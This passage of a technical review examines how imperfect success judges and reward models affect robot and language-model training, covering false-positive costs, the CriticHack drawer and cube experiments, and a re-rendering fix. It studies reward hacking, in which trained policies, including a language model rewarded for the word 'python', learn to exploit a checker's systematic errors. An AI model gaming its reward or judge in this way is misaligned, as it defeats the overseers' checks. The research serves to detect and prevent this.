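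Whether false positives or false negatives do more harm also depends on whether the comparison holds error rates or the number of wrong labels equal. A robot that succeeds 10% of the time fails nine times for every success, so raising the FPR by one point creates nine times as many wrong labels as lowering the TPR by one point. Suppose instead that two judges each mislabel 5 of 100 attempts, of which 10 were successes. The first judge makes only false negatives, so its *J* is 0.5 and its *J*/σ is 2.3. The second makes only false positives, so its *J* is 0.94 and its *J*/σ is 2.6. Per wrong label, false positives would then do a little less harm in reinforcement learning. Imitation learning would still get cleaner data from the first judge, which keeps five successes and no failures, than from the second, which keeps ten successes and five failures.

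#### Verdicts that end the attempt

A false positive does additional harm if the verdict also stops the robot. Liang and colleagues used reinforcement learning to teach a real arm to move a bowl from a tall dish rack to the table. They started with a VLA called π<sub>0</sub>, which succeeded 20% of the time. They left it unchanged and trained a second, small policy to steer it by choosing the random noise from which it generates movements. The reward model, Robometer in one run and RoboReward in another, supplied the reward and also determined when an attempt counted as a success. An attempt ended after 240 steps, or earlier if Robometer's success probability rose above 0.6 or RoboReward's score was 5 out of 5.

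After about 40 minutes of practice, the arm succeeded 85% of the time with Robometer and 55% with RoboReward. Whenever RoboReward gave the maximum score for picking up the wrong object, the attempt ended before the arm could try for the bowl, and the reward reinforced the mistake. In a longer task, the arm had to put corn in a pot and then put the lid on, and the second stage began when the first was labeled a success. The success rate rose from 20% to 70% with Robometer but was still 20% with RoboReward.

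These results are consistent with the idea that false positives harm training, but they don't isolate the cause. Each success rate comes from only 20 test attempts, so the first comparison is 17 successes against 11, and luck could explain part of the gap. The arm also received more detailed feedback from Robometer's progress estimates than from RoboReward's five grades.

Repeated checks make false positives more harmful, because a single one ends the attempt, while a false negative only delays the end until a later check. If errors are independent, a judge with an FPR of 5% that checks an unfinished attempt 20 times has a 64% chance (1 − 0.95<sup>20</sup>) of stopping it too early. A judge that misses half of all successes would need only two checks on average to detect that the robot had finished.

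Hu, Shridhar and colleagues (2026), in *What Matters in Orchestrating Robot Policies*, found this asymmetry in a simulated two-armed robot. A VLM gave short commands to a VLA, and a success judge decided when to move on to the next command. The team corrupted the judge's verdicts with a probability of 10%, 30% or 50%. At 10%, neither false positives nor false negatives did any harm. As the rate rose, false positives sharply reduced the robot's success, apparently because the VLM moved on from commands the robot had not completed. False negatives had a moderate effect.

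Hu and colleagues didn't train a policy on these verdicts, so the experiment supports only the argument about stopping too early. They also caution that they drew the errors independently at each check. A real judge that misses a success because the gripper hides the object will probably miss it at the next check too, and the command could keep running for a long time.

#### Rewards that discourage exploration

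False rewards can also keep a policy from looking for the real goal. *The Dark Side of Rich Rewards* (Huang, Liu and colleagues, 2024) studied this in three game environments, using rewards based on the similarity between a VLM's internal representations of the instruction and of the agent's behaviour. In Montezuma's Revenge, an Atari game, agents received rewards even for falling off cliffs. In Minigrid, a simple grid world, an agent rewarded only for finding new situations scored 55.5, and adding a VLM reward cut its score to 17.3. False positives can't account for all of that drop, because the VLM reward in Minigrid also missed many real successes.

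To separate the two errors, Huang and colleagues built an artificial judge that had the locations of the real subgoals. One version failed to reward some of them. The other rewarded all of them but also gave a small reward, once each, in other places on the map. The agents' scores fell further with the false rewards than with the missed ones. The researchers explain this by treating a subgoal reward as an estimate of how close the agent is to the final goal. An estimate that is too high makes the agent overvalue a place it will have to leave again. They prove that overestimates of this kind raise an upper bound on how far the policy can fall short of the best one, while missed rewards don't. The bound covers the worst case, so it doesn't show that a typical false reward does more harm than a missed one.

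Huang and colleagues acknowledge that their tasks had extremely sparse rewards, which may exaggerate the effect. The comparison also didn't match the two error rates, since one was a share of subgoals and the other a share of the map. A false reward in a particular place is a systematic error, so the test is weak evidence about random errors.

#### Results that don't favour either error

Plesner, Guzmán and Athalye (2026), in *An Imperfect Verifier is Good Enough*, also trained language models to write programs, but they inverted the verdicts on whole groups of 16 answers. With correct verdicts, their main model's average score was 0.890. Inverting up to 20% of the groups lowered the score by less than one percentage point, and inverting 30% lowered it by about two, although the confidence intervals include larger drops. At 40% and above, the score fell sharply. Inverting verdicts on individual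 answers did more harm. At a rate of 10%, it lowered the score by three to five points in the one or two runs of each kind.

Inverting every label in a group reverses the ranking of its answers, but the unaffected groups outnumber the reversed ones as long as fewer than half are inverted. Individual flips scramble the ranking within a group. A success judge that errs independently on each attempt produces errors like these individual flips, so robot training may not benefit from the higher tolerance for inverted groups. Plesner and colleagues also drew new errors each time a problem came up, whereas a judge that consistently misjudges a certain kind of attempt would repeat the same error.

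They also varied the false-positive and false-negative rates separately, in 25 combinations, but the design could not separate their effects. A false-negative event turned every pass in the group into a fail, and a false-positive event turned every fail into a pass. Either way, all the answers in the group ended up with the same label, which left nothing to compare. They therefore draw no general conclusion about whether to favour precision or recall. Gupta and Joshi accept Rad and colleagues' finding that false positives do more harm at equal *J*, but they list whether to maximise precision or *J* as unresolved.

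False negatives also harm training. Gupta and Joshi describe a maths study in which a rule-based checker rejected some correct answers. This slowed early learning, and the final score was 51.8, compared with 54.5 after the researchers corrected the verdicts. The harm could be greater for a robot that succeeds in only two of its first 100 attempts, since one false negative would discard half of the successes it could learn from.

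### Errors that depend on the situation

All of these formulas assume that the TPR and FPR are the same in every situation, which is rarely true. One verifier in Gupta and Joshi's review rejected 49% of the correct answers to the hardest quarter of problems, but only 0.6% of those to the easiest quarter. In another study in the review, which used real judges instead of artificial noise, judges with an accuracy of 81% or less made a language model worse than before training. A judge that is right 81% of the time has a clearly positive *J* unless successes or failures were very rare, so random errors should only have slowed the model's learning.

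The drawer example shows how this can happen. Suppose again that the TPR is 90%, the FPR 5% and the success rate 10%, but that all the false passes have the same cause. In 45 of 1,000 attempts the arm opens the upper drawer instead of the middle one, and the judge passes all 45 and no other failure. *J* is still 0.85, and a third of the kept data are still failures. If the policy copies the kept attempts in proportion to their frequency, it will open the upper drawer 33% of the time, up from 4.5%. If the judge's errors were random, the rate would fall to 1.7%.

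In reinforcement learning the ranking is now wrong, even though *J* is high. Opening the upper drawer always earns a pass, while opening the middle one earns one only 90% of the time, so the policy with the highest expected reward opens the wrong drawer every time.

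## How a policy learns to exploit its judge's mistakes

Few training runs last long enough to reach the policy with the highest expected reward, so in practice it matters more which of a judge's mistakes become frequent during training, and how quickly.

A judge's false positive rate (FPR) depends on the kinds of failure it judges, and training changes those. In the drawer example, every false pass was an attempt that opened the upper drawer. If a policy copied the passed attempts, all its remaining failures would be upper-drawer openings. The FPR would rise from 5% to 100% and *J* would fall from 0.85 to −0.10, with no change to the judge. If the errors were random, the FPR would stay at 5%, because no behaviour makes a random error more likely.

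Gupta and Joshi call a systematic false positive exploitable if the policy can produce the behaviour that triggers it often enough for training to reinforce it. In their arithmetic experiments, the checker wrongly passed answers containing a particular word. A language model trained with "python" as the trigger ended up solving 0.6% of the problems, compared with 85.6% with a correct checker. With the opening word "Certainly" as the trigger, the score levelled off at 64.3%. The model did not adopt a trigger that worked only half the time.

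*Delay, Plateau, or Collapse* (2026) attributes the harm from such triggers to how common the behaviour is before training and how well it agrees with the true goal. A checker with a lower average error rate can produce a worse model. In one test, the checker accepted any number within an interval around the correct answer. Removing one side of the interval lowered the initial false positive rate, but the trained models ended up worse, probably because every accepted error now pushed them in the same direction.

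Robots exploit reward models too. In *SOLE-R1*, Schroeder, Weng and colleagues (2026) trained robots on 40 tasks, starting from random movements, with a VLM's progress estimates as the only reward. They then compared the highest estimated progress on each task with the highest true reward. When GPT-5 or a Gemini model supplied the reward, most failed runs had high estimated progress and little real progress. Chance errors may explain part of this gap, because a single inflated estimate is enough to raise the highest value. When runs failed with the team's own reward model, SOLE-R1, it was more often because the rewards were too flat or noisy to learn from. Policies exploited SOLE-R1 far more when the team trained it only on expert videos, because it then gave high progress estimates to states that merely looked close to the goal.

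### Opening the wrong drawer

An engineer would have noticed the problem in those runs from their low success rate. CriticHack (Luo et al.) studies a case that is harder to notice, in which the policy's success rate and its exploitation of the reward model both increase.

In the experiment, a simulated arm had to open the middle drawer of a cabinet by at least 54 mm while the upper drawer was already partly open. An attempt counted as a wrong-object failure if the arm did not open the middle drawer far enough and pulled the upper one out more than 20 mm further. The initial policy was a diffusion policy trained on demonstrations, which generates movements by starting with random numbers and removing noise step by step. Each reinforcement learning run then took 40 rounds of 126 attempts. The reward was Robometer's success probability at the last of eight frames. The control runs instead used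 the simulator's own completion signal, which was the distance the middle drawer had opened divided by 54 mm, capped at 1.

Luo and colleagues tested every policy on the same 512 simulated trials. The initial policy succeeded in 17.2% of them and had a wrong-object failure in 14.1%. The table shows the average change in percentage points after training.

| Reward | Runs | Success | Wrong-object failures |
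|---|---|---|---|
| Robometer | 5 | +10.2 | +10.9 |
| RoboReward 8B | 3 | +5.9 | +11.6 |
| Completion signal | 5 | +13.9 | +1.6 |

The 1.6 points in the last row are within the 3.6-point margin of error. Wrong-object failures rose by 9 to 14 points in all five Robometer runs. Three more runs with Robometer and three more with the completion signal gave similar results, and the difference between the two rewards over all sixteen runs was 8.3 points. The runs shared a starting policy, a training method and a drawer layout, so the reward must have caused the difference.

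Training with Robometer raised the success rate from 17% to 27%, but the success rate alone doesn't show how the failures changed. Luo and colleagues repeated the experiment from a different initial policy and compared each trial before and after training. Over five Robometer runs, 302 attempts that had achieved little became successes and 189 became wrong-object failures. Only 45 successes became wrong-object failures, and 50 wrong-object failures became successes. Training mostly turned attempts that opened nothing into attempts that opened a drawer, but almost two in five of those opened the wrong drawer.

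The team then ran the trained policies on a real arm, a Franka Research 3, in front of a full-size copy of the cabinet. Wrong-object failures rose from 8.3% of 120 trials with the initial policy to 24.2% after training on Robometer, compared with 10.0% after training on the completion signal. The uncertainty interval for the 14-point gap between Robometer and the completion signal is roughly 4 to 25 points. Success rose from 10.8% to 17.5% with Robometer and to 20.0% with the completion signal. All the training took place in simulation, so the test shows that the wrong-object behavior transfers to a real robot, but not whether training on real camera images would have produced it.

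### Why the overall accuracy looked good

An exact formula connects Robometer's overall AUROC of .850 on the initial policy's attempts with its .539 for successes against wrong-object failures. The overall figure is a weighted average of the AUROC against wrong-object failures and the AUROC against all other failures:

$$A_{\text{all}}=\lambda\,A_{\text{wrong}}+(1-\lambda)\,A_{\text{other}}$$

The weight λ is the share of failures that are wrong-object failures. The initial policy failed 424 times, and 72 of these were wrong-object failures, so λ is 0.17. The AUROC was .539 against wrong-object failures and .914 against the other 352, so the AUROC against all failures was 0.17 × .539 + 0.83 × .914 = .850.

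There were so few wrong-object failures that the overall AUROC could hardly have exposed the problem. It would have been .76 even if the reward model had scored every wrong-object failure above every success, and .93 if it had scored every one of them below every success.

To find the cause, Luo and colleagues rescored 3,584 stored attempts with different instructions. When they replaced "open the middle drawer" with "pick up the cup", the scores fell almost to zero. When they replaced it with "open the top drawer", attempts that had opened the middle drawer scored 0.75 on average, up from 0.68 under the correct instruction. Attempts that had opened the top drawer scored about 0.6 under both instructions. Robometer's scores evidently depended on the kind of task and hardly at all on which drawer the instruction named. RoboReward 8B had the same weakness.

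Robometer's training data may explain this. Liang and colleagues included mismatched examples, made by pairing a recording with the instruction from another and labeling the pair as zero progress. But they drew the pairs from a million recordings of very different tasks, so few pairs can have involved two drawers of the same cabinet.

### Which mistakes grow

Wrong-object failures became more frequent even though Robometer scored them slightly below successes. Luo and colleagues explain this with a standard result about reinforcement learning that penalises a policy for moving away from its starting point. Let π<sub>0</sub>(τ) be the probability that the initial policy produces the attempt τ, let π(τ) be the same for the trained policy, and let *r*(τ) be the score. Training maximises

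$$\mathbb{E}_{\pi}[r(\tau)]-\beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_0),\qquad \mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_0)=\mathbb{E}_{\pi}\!\left[\log\frac{\pi(\tau)}{\pi_0(\tau)}\right]$$

The Kullback–Leibler divergence, KL, measures how far the trained policy has moved, and β sets the size of the penalty. At the maximum, shifting a little probability from one attempt to another can't improve the total. This requires *r*(τ) − β log(π(τ)/π<sub>0</sub>(τ)) to have the same value for every attempt. Solving for π gives

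$$\pi(\tau)\;\propto\;\pi_0(\tau)\,e^{\,r(\tau)/\beta}$$

The new probability of an attempt is its old probability times an exponential of its score, rescaled so that all the probabilities add up to 1. A small 1/β means weak optimisation, which leaves the policy close to where it started. Adding up the attempts with the same outcome *c* and taking the slope at 1/β = 0 gives the change in how often that outcome occurs:

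$$\left.\frac{\partial \log p(c)}{\partial(1/\beta)}\right|_{1/\beta=0}=\mathbb{E}_{\pi_0}[r\mid c]-\mathbb{E}_{\pi_0}[r]$$

Under weak optimisation, an outcome becomes more frequent if its mean score is above the mean score of the attempts it competes with, whether or not the outcome is a success. On the drawer task, it competes with all of the initial policy's attempts.

On the drawer task, successes scored .64 on average, wrong-object failures .61 and all attempts .32. Both outcomes scored far above the overall mean, so the rule predicts that their shares will grow. The other failures must average about .18 for the overall mean to be .32. If we assume for simplicity that every attempt with the same outcome gets the same score, and set 1/β = 1, the weights are *e*<sup>.64</sup> = 1.90 for successes, *e*<sup>.61</sup> = 1.84 for wrong-object failures and *e*<sup>.18</sup> = 1.20 for the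 rest. Multiplying these by the starting shares and rescaling gives the second row of the table.

| 1/β | Successes | Wrong-object failures | Other failures |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (initial policy) | 17% | 14% | 69% |
| 1 | 23% | 18% | 58% |
| 3 | 36% | 27% | 37% |
| 9 | 59% | 37% | 4% |
| 67 | 90% | 10% | 0% |

The share of wrong-object failures grows as the share of low-scoring failures shrinks, until the low-scoring failures have almost disappeared. The score gap of .03 between successes and wrong-object failures starts to matter only after that, and its effect is so gradual that the optimisation has to become about seven times stronger to bring wrong-object failures below their starting share.

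Real scores vary among attempts with the same outcome, and strong optimisation favours whichever attempts score highest. If those are wrong-object failures, they also replace successes. Luo and colleagues saw this in a more restricted version of the drawer task, where training could only choose among 24 fixed noise sequences for an otherwise frozen policy. In one run, Robometer's mean score rose from .30 to .79 while successes fell from 12 to 4 out of 64 and wrong-object failures rose from 8 to 54. Tracking the success rate would have revealed the problem in this case. With the completion signal as the reward, the same set-up reached 54 successes.

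The rule predicts the direction of a change better than its size. Luo and colleagues reweighted the initial policy's 512 attempts by their individual scores, choosing β so that the mean score rose as much as it had in training. This predicted that success would rise by 9.7 points and wrong-object failures by 7.2. Across the eight Robometer runs, they rose by an average of 10.0 and 10.2. For a reward that multiplied Robometer's score by the output of a separate success classifier, the predicted gain in success was 27.7 points, but the runs gained only 15.5. One reason is that reweighting only changes how often existing behaviour occurs, while training can also produce new behaviour.

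### Predictions for a stacking task

In the second task, the arm had to put a bright red cube on a wooden block, next to a decoy cube that was either blue or almost the same red. The initial policy had learned from 48 demonstrations, half of which stacked the decoy, and it chose a cube mainly by its position on the table. Training such a policy to reach more often for one position makes it reach less often for the other. Wrong-object stacks therefore compete with correct stacks, so the mean scores to compare are those of wrong-object stacks and correct stacks.

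With the near-red decoy, Robometer gave higher scores to stacks made with the cube from one of the two positions, regardless of which cube it was. Before training, Luo and colleagues predicted that wrong-object stacks would increase if the decoy stood in the favoured position but not if the target did. Both predictions held. With the decoy in the favoured position, wrong-object stacks rose from 20% to 69% of attempts. With the cubes swapped, wrong-object stacks fell from 18% to zero and the success rate reached 88%. Both cases used the same reward model, starting policy and training method.

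In a third arrangement, the decoy was again in the favoured position, but its colour alternated between near-red and blue. Robometer distinguished blue from red well enough to score blue stacks low. Because the policy chose the same position for both colours, the team predicted that the blue trials would shift its choice towards the target in the near-red trials too. Wrong-object stacks again fell to zero.

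### A check before training

The rule uses only attempts by the initial policy, so a team can apply it before training. Luo and colleagues propose a check in which the initial policy runs once through the test trials and the team labels each attempt as a success, a wrong-object failure or another failure. The candidate reward model then scores every attempt. If the wrong-object failures score higher on average than the attempts they compete with, training will probably make them more frequent. The check took between 120 and 512 attempts, compared with 5,040 for a single training run.

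The check's prediction was correct in all nine studies where the team tried it, and in seven of them the team made the prediction before training. The check predicted an increase in five studies and no increase in four. The nine studies are closely related, though, since they cover two tasks and eight of them used Robometer or a variant of it to supply the reward. The team also applied the check to videos of the initial policy on the real arm. Wrong-object failures scored .59 in those videos, against a mean of .10, so the check would have given the same warning from real images.

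The check requires labeled outcomes. A simulator can label them from the positions of the objects, but on real hardware a person would have to watch a few hundred videos. The check also covers only the kinds of failure that the team thought to label and that the initial policy already produces, so it would miss a trick that the policy discovers halfway through training.

To predict whether a mistake will become more common, the team must also know which attempts to compare its score with. When the cubes swapped places, wrong-object stacks scored .52 on average, above the overall mean of .34 but below the .73 of correct stacks. Comparing them with the overall mean, which works for the drawer, would have predicted an increase, but wrong-object stacks disappeared. Luo and colleagues knew which comparison to use because they had studied how the policy chose a cube. With a general-purpose policy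 in a cluttered kitchen, the right comparison may be much less clear.

### Scoring attempts with the other objects put back

If the check gives a warning, limiting how far training moves the policy from its starting point doesn't solve the problem. Luo and colleagues measured their policies every ten rounds and found that wrong-object failures increased steadily as the policies moved further from that point. They also tried scoring each attempt under both instructions and subtracting the score for "open the top drawer" from the score for "open the middle drawer". This didn't help either. Because Robometer hardly distinguished the drawers, the difference ranked wrong-object failures above successes.

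Removing the evidence that earned the undeserved score did work. After each attempt, the simulator recreated the scene at each of the eight moments that Robometer would receive. It moved every object that the instruction did not name back to its starting position, left the robot and the named object as they were, and rendered the images again. If the robot had opened the upper drawer when the instruction named something else, the new images showed its arm in front of a cabinet whose drawers had not moved. On the initial policy's attempts, the mean score fell from .61 to .19 for wrong-object failures, but only from .64 to .61 for successes.

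Training on this re-rendered reward raised success on the drawer task by 14.1 points and wrong-object failures by 1.9 points, about the same as training on the completion signal. In the stacking arrangement that had gone wrong, success rose from 19% to 82%, and the policy no longer made any wrong-object stacks. On the real arm, policies trained on the re-rendered reward failed by acting on the wrong object in 10.8% of trials, compared with 24.2% for policies trained on the original Robometer reward, and succeeded about as often.

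Two control experiments support the explanation. In the first, rendering the images again without moving anything back did not fix the problem, so the new images alone were not responsible for the improvement. The second gave no reward whenever an unnamed object had moved by more than a millimetre. This rule was far too strict for the drawer task, where the arm had nudged another drawer in 85 of the initial policy's 88 successes, and training on it reduced the successes from 88 to 25.

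The method needs a simulator that can restore and edit the scene, so it can't score attempts on a real robot. It also addresses only one kind of mistake. It would miss a bolt turned halfway or a toy held just above a towel, because these errors involve the named object and would look the same after re-rendering. An arm that opened both drawers would still get the full score. And if a task required the robot to move something the instruction doesn't mention, such as a box in front of the drawer, putting it back would produce an image that makes no physical sense.

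### Does accuracy predict the trained policy?

CriticHack suggests that a reward model's accuracy on recorded attempts is a poor predictor of the policy it will produce. Luo and colleagues cite a proof that a reward model with a low prediction error can indeed lead to a policy far from the best one. But in several experiments, more accurate reward models did train better robots.

Lee and colleagues tested whether a judge's accuracy predicts the performance of the policy trained with it, using Robomimic, a set of simulated tasks for robot arms. They fine-tuned a VLM to grade attempts from 1 to 5 and saved copies at several stages. They then ran reinforcement learning on three tasks, using each copy and the untuned original as the judge. The judges' accuracy on held-out attempts correlated with the trained policies' performance at *r* = 0.83.

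In a related experiment, a VLM trained to give only pass or fail was a clearly worse reward than one trained to estimate progress. But the simulator's correct pass-or-fail labels worked at least as well as the progress estimates. This suggests that mistakes in the VLM's pass-or-fail labels hurt the policies trained on them more than the lack of detail did.

They also trained a real WidowX arm with three sources of reward. The table shows the share of 20 trials in which the arm succeeded.

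| Reward | Move a toy monkey onto a towel | Open a drawer |
|---|---|---|
| None (initial policy) | 5% | 10% |
| Gemini Robotics-ER 1.5 | 10% | 45% |
| RoboReward 8B | 50% | 80% |
| Human labels | 75% | 90% |

RoboReward 8B, which had the lower error of the two models on RoboRewardBench, produced the better policy on both tasks. Lee and colleagues take this as evidence that progress on the benchmark leads to better robots. The result is encouraging, but with only two models, a benchmark with no predictive value would rank them correctly half the time. The small number of trials also makes the gap between model and human labels uncertain. On the monkey task, the gap is between 10 successes and 15.

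Other teams report similar results. Liang and colleagues trained three versions of Robometer on simulated data, and the version that ranked attempts best also led to the fastest learning on two new tasks. *Grana* (2026) compared four reward models on two real tasks, and the models with lower error produced policies that did as well or better. *Reinforcing VLAs in Task-Agnostic World Models* (2026) reports that two reward models were least reliable on one of four groups of simulated tasks, and that reinforcement learning also helped least there. This evidence is weaker because the groups differ in other ways too.

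The most direct evidence on the other side comes from Thiruvenkadam, Patel and Bharadhwaj (2026), in *The Right Kind of Wrong*. They adapted four versions of Robometer to their robot arm, each with failure examples from a different source, then used these and the original as rewards on three tasks. Across the 15 combinations of reward model and task, the policy's success correlated at *r* = 0.40 with how well the reward model ranked recorded attempts, and at only 0.24 with the model's AUROC. Correlations of this size could easily arise by chance in so small a sample (*p* = 0.14 and 0.39).

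The recorded attempts did reveal the one plainly broken reward. On a cup-stacking task, training with the original Robometer reduced success from 45% to 5%. Some cups were already stacked at the start, and Robometer's progress estimate was about 0.5 before anything had moved. The reward in these runs also included a person's judgment of whether the attempt succeeded, so correct success labels were not enough to prevent the drop.

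#### How both results can hold

The studies compared different ranges of reward models. Lee and colleagues included everything from an untuned VLM to a fully trained one, a range wide enough that accuracy ought to matter. Most of the models that Thiruvenkadam and colleagues compared were reasonably good, so there were smaller differences in accuracy to explain the results. Each of their success rates also comes from only 20 trials. With 15 data points, an observed correlation of 0.40 is compatible with a true value anywhere from slightly below zero to about 0.75. Their results therefore show that accuracy is a poor way to choose between good reward models, at least with samples of this size, but not that accuracy is irrelevant.

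Policies also differ in how easily they can exploit the judge's mistakes. The three Robomimic tasks (lifting a cube, moving a can and fitting a nut onto a peg) each have only one object to pick up, so the arm can't pick up the wrong one. In *Grana*, the policies learned from a fixed set of recordings that the reward models had already scored. Such a policy can copy an overrated attempt, but it can't try variations during training and find one that scores higher. The drawer policy in CriticHack, by contrast, practised with the reward model for thousands of attempts, and one in seven of its initial attempts was already a mistake that Robometer scored highly.

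The studies also measured different things. Lee and colleagues measured how often the trained robot succeeds, and Robometer's AUROC of .850 was not misleading about that. Training with Robometer raised success by 10.2 points, about three quarters of the gain from the completion signal. But the AUROC did not show how the robot would behave when it failed. This hardly matters if doing nothing and opening the wrong drawer are equally bad, but it matters for a robot that fetches medicines, because bringing the wrong bottle is much worse than bringing none.

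Overall accuracy is thus a reasonable way to reject the worst reward models, but not to tell which failures the remaining ones will encourage. Even measuring accuracy on the relevant pair of outcomes may not help. In the restricted version of the drawer task, Luo and colleagues compared two predictors of the growth in wrong-object failures. The AUROC between successes and wrong-object failures had a correlation of only .10 with that growth, while the amount by which wrong-object failures outscored the average attempt had a correlation of .80. This comparison rests on just five training runs.

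## What changes when judging and training are repeated

Robot teams often train in rounds. The policy makes a batch of attempts, the judge labels them, and the team retrains the policy on those labels. The same judge then labels the retrained policy's attempts. The mix of failures changes between rounds because training removes some kinds of failure faster than others. The reweighting rule of Luo and colleagues predicts one round of this change from the initial policy's scores. By the next round, the judge's FPR may have changed too, as it did in the drawer example.

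In general, let *f*<sub>k</sub> be the share of failures that are of kind *k*, and let *a*<sub>k</sub> be the share of that kind that the judge passes. Then

$$\text{FPR}=\sum_k f_k\,a_k$$

Training changes the *f*<sub>k</sub>. In an invented example, a judge passes 2% of the failures that are clearly visible to the camera and 60% of those hidden from it. The table shows 1,000 attempts by an early and a later policy.

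| | Early policy | Later policy |
|---|---|---|
| Successes | 100 | 900 |
| Visible failures (of which passed) | 850 (17) | 60 (1) |
| Hidden failures (of which passed) | 50 (30) | 40 (24) |
| FPR | 5% | 25% |

The FPR is almost five times as high, although the judge passes fewer failures in total and fewer hidden ones. A team that measured an FPR of 5% at the start and never checked again would expect about five false passes from the later policy, but there are 25.

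The effect of the higher FPR depends on how the labels are used. If the TPR is 90%, failures make up 34% of the early policy's passed attempts but only 3% of the later policy's, so imitation learning gets cleaner data despite the higher FPR. In reinforcement learning, *J* falls from 0.85 to 0.65, and nearly all the remaining false rewards go to one kind of failure. An operator who relies on the judge to report failures would miss a quarter of them. Measuring the FPR again also takes more attempts as the policy improves, because collecting 100 failures takes about 110 attempts at the start and 1,000 at the end.

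### Fewer failures, but harder to detect

Guan, Zhang and colleagues (2026) measured such a shift in *When Better Policies Leave Harder Failures*, using a simulated task in which a robot arm puts a 4 cm cube in a tray. Their policy is a scripted controller. Training adjusts how often it chooses each value of settings such as release height, horizontal offset and whether to open the gripper at all. In each round, the controller made 100 attempts, and the team refitted it to those that the simulator confirmed as successes. The judge, a Qwen model with 27 billion parameters, judged the final image from a low camera in front of the tray. Its verdicts did not affect training, so the policy could not learn to exploit the judge.

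The failure studied here is a hover, in which the gripper still holds the cube above the tray floor. The table gives averages over 20 runs. The middle column shows results after the team refitted the controller to all its attempts, good and bad.

| | Untrained | Refitted to all attempts | Trained on true successes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Success rate | 66.8% | 66.7% | 97.0% |
| Hovers, as a share of attempts | 15.9% | 17.6% | 1.8% |
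| Hovers that the judge passed, as a share of attempts | 5.0% | 7.2% | 0.9% |
| Chance that the judge passed a hover | 31.1% | 41.4% | 50.0% |
| Share of hovers below the tray's rim | 31.3% | 45.7% | 52.6% |

Training cut the number of undetected hovers by more than four fifths, but the hovers that remained were 18.9 percentage points more likely to go undetected (uncertainty interval 9.7 to 28.1). The interval is wide because each trained run had only 4 to 15 hovers left.

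The last row points to the tray's rim as the cause. The rim stands 2 cm above the tray floor, and from a low camera it can hide the gap under a cube that the gripper has lowered past the rim's top. In a separate test with 40 scenes, the judge passed none of the 160 hovers above the rim and 148 of the 160 below it. With a camera directly overhead, it passed none of the hovers below the rim, and with a camera at the side it passed 16. An oblique camera was worse than the original. With it, the judge passed all 160 hovers below the rim and 85 of those above it, presumably because height is hard to see from that angle.

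A test before training had missed the problem. The judge passed no failures on a set of posed scenes with this camera, but every hover in the set was above the rim. When the team later used the judge to select training data, hovers made up 81% of the failures it passed.

Training on correct labels still leaves low hovers behind because the controller draws its height from the same distribution whether or not it then releases the cube. When it learns to release lower, it therefore also goes lower in the attempts where it fails to release. The fitting procedure also caps the probability of release at 98%, so a few hovers always remain. Over half of the increase appeared in the middle column, where attempts were not selected for success, so much of it comes from how the team fitted the controller.

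Guan and colleagues acknowledge that a neural-network policy may not link heights in this way, and they showed the effect for only one combination of judge, task and camera. As a counterexample, their result proves that a judge can become worse at detecting a policy's failures even when every training label is correct, but not that this usually happens. If training removed the hidden failures first, the FPR would fall.

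### Systematic and random errors at the same rate

In other experiments, Guan and colleagues used the judge's verdicts to select the training data. They combined two judges, two tasks (the tray and stacking one cube on another) and two cameras into eight settings, with five runs of each. For comparison, they shuffled the verdicts in each round, separately among the successes and among the failures. This kept the TPR and FPR of that batch but made the errors random.

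The team then counted the failures that each judge had tended to miss on the posed scenes. In the one setting where the judge had missed none, they counted hovers instead. In all eight settings, these failures were more common after training on the judge's real verdicts than after training on shuffled ones. The difference ranged from 0.2 to 14.2 percentage points and was clearly above zero in four settings. It was largest when Qwen3-VL 8B judged the tray task through the front camera, where the model often passed cubes that had landed behind the tray. These failures made up 15.4% of the final attempts with real verdicts and 1.2% with shuffled ones, while success was 75.8% and 92.8% respectively. The five runs with real verdicts varied widely, with 15, 0, 10, 31 and 21 such failures per 100 attempts. When the larger Qwen model judged the same task through the same camera, hovers made up 3.2%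 of attempts with real verdicts and 3.0% with shuffled ones.

This is direct evidence from a robot task that the pattern of a judge's errors can matter as much as their rate. The comparison isn't perfectly matched, because the two policies diverge after the first round and produce different attempts to judge. In an earlier run of the experiment, training on the judge's verdicts, despite their systematic errors, reduced the failures the judge tended to miss in six of seven settings, though less than training on correct labels did. The exception was again Qwen3-VL 8B with the front camera and the tray, where those failures rose by 7.8 points.

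Guan and colleagues tried a forecast that measured each *a*<sub>k</sub> once and then tracked only the mix of failures, and it did badly. In one setting they predicted that the missed kinds of failure would end at 0.3% of attempts, but they ended at 16.0%. The judge's pass rate for those kinds, divided by its pass rate for successes, was 0.45 on the posed scenes, 0.82 on the initial policy's attempts and 0.97 four rounds later. A category such as "hover" contains easy and hard cases, and the balance between them also shifts.

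### A judge trained on its own labels

An obvious response is to retrain the judge as the policy changes. This needs new labels, and the cheapest come from the judge itself. Training a model on its own predictions for unlabelled data is called pseudo-labelling, and it often works, because correct predictions on many examples can improve the model on similar ones. But it can't directly correct a mistake. Suppose the judge gives a failed attempt a success probability *p* of 0.8, computed from a raw score *z*. With the usual training loss *L* and a label *y*, the slope is

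$$\frac{\partial L}{\partial z}=p-y$$

If the judge rounds its prediction of 0.8 to a pass (*y* = 1) and uses that as the label, the slope is −0.2, so training raises the score and makes the judge more confident in its mistake. If it uses 0.8 as the label, the slope is zero and training doesn't correct the mistake. A true label (*y* = 0) gives a slope of 0.8, so training lowers the score. This correction is stronger when the judge is more confident in its mistake.

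Researchers call this self-reinforcement confirmation bias. Arazo, Ortego and colleagues (2019), in *Pseudo-Labeling and Confirmation Bias in Deep Semi-Supervised Learning*, found that an image classifier became much more certain of its wrong predictions during such training. With 500 labelled photographs, it misclassified 52.4% of the validation images. The error fell to 35.1% when at least 16 of the 100 images in every training batch had true labels. Blending pairs of images and their labels, which makes a model less overconfident, reduced the error to 32.1% alone and to 13.7% when combined with the first measure. With 4,000 labelled photographs and no blending, guaranteeing 16 per batch lowered the error only from 11.4% to 10.9%, since true labels were already common.

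*Rescuing Discarded Boundary Samples in Semi-Supervised Learning* (2026) describes the usual remedy, which is to train only on confident predictions. This removes low-confidence mistakes but keeps high-confidence ones. *ADAPT* (2025), a paper on malware detection, points out that the filter relies on confidence reflecting accuracy, and confirmation bias weakens that link.

Arazo and colleagues used the existing labels more often and added no new ones. A robot's judge probably needs new labels, because true labels for the initial policy's attempts give little information about failures that appear later. For example, a hundred correctly labelled examples of a high hover would not teach a judge to recognise a low hover.

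*EvoHIL* (Zhang, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) retrained a success classifier during reinforcement learning. An image counted as a success in the classifier's training data only if a person had confirmed it. All other images were provisionally labeled as failures, even if the classifier had passed them and the robot had received the reward. This rule kept the classifier's own passes from becoming success labels, but it also mislabeled real successes that nobody confirmed.

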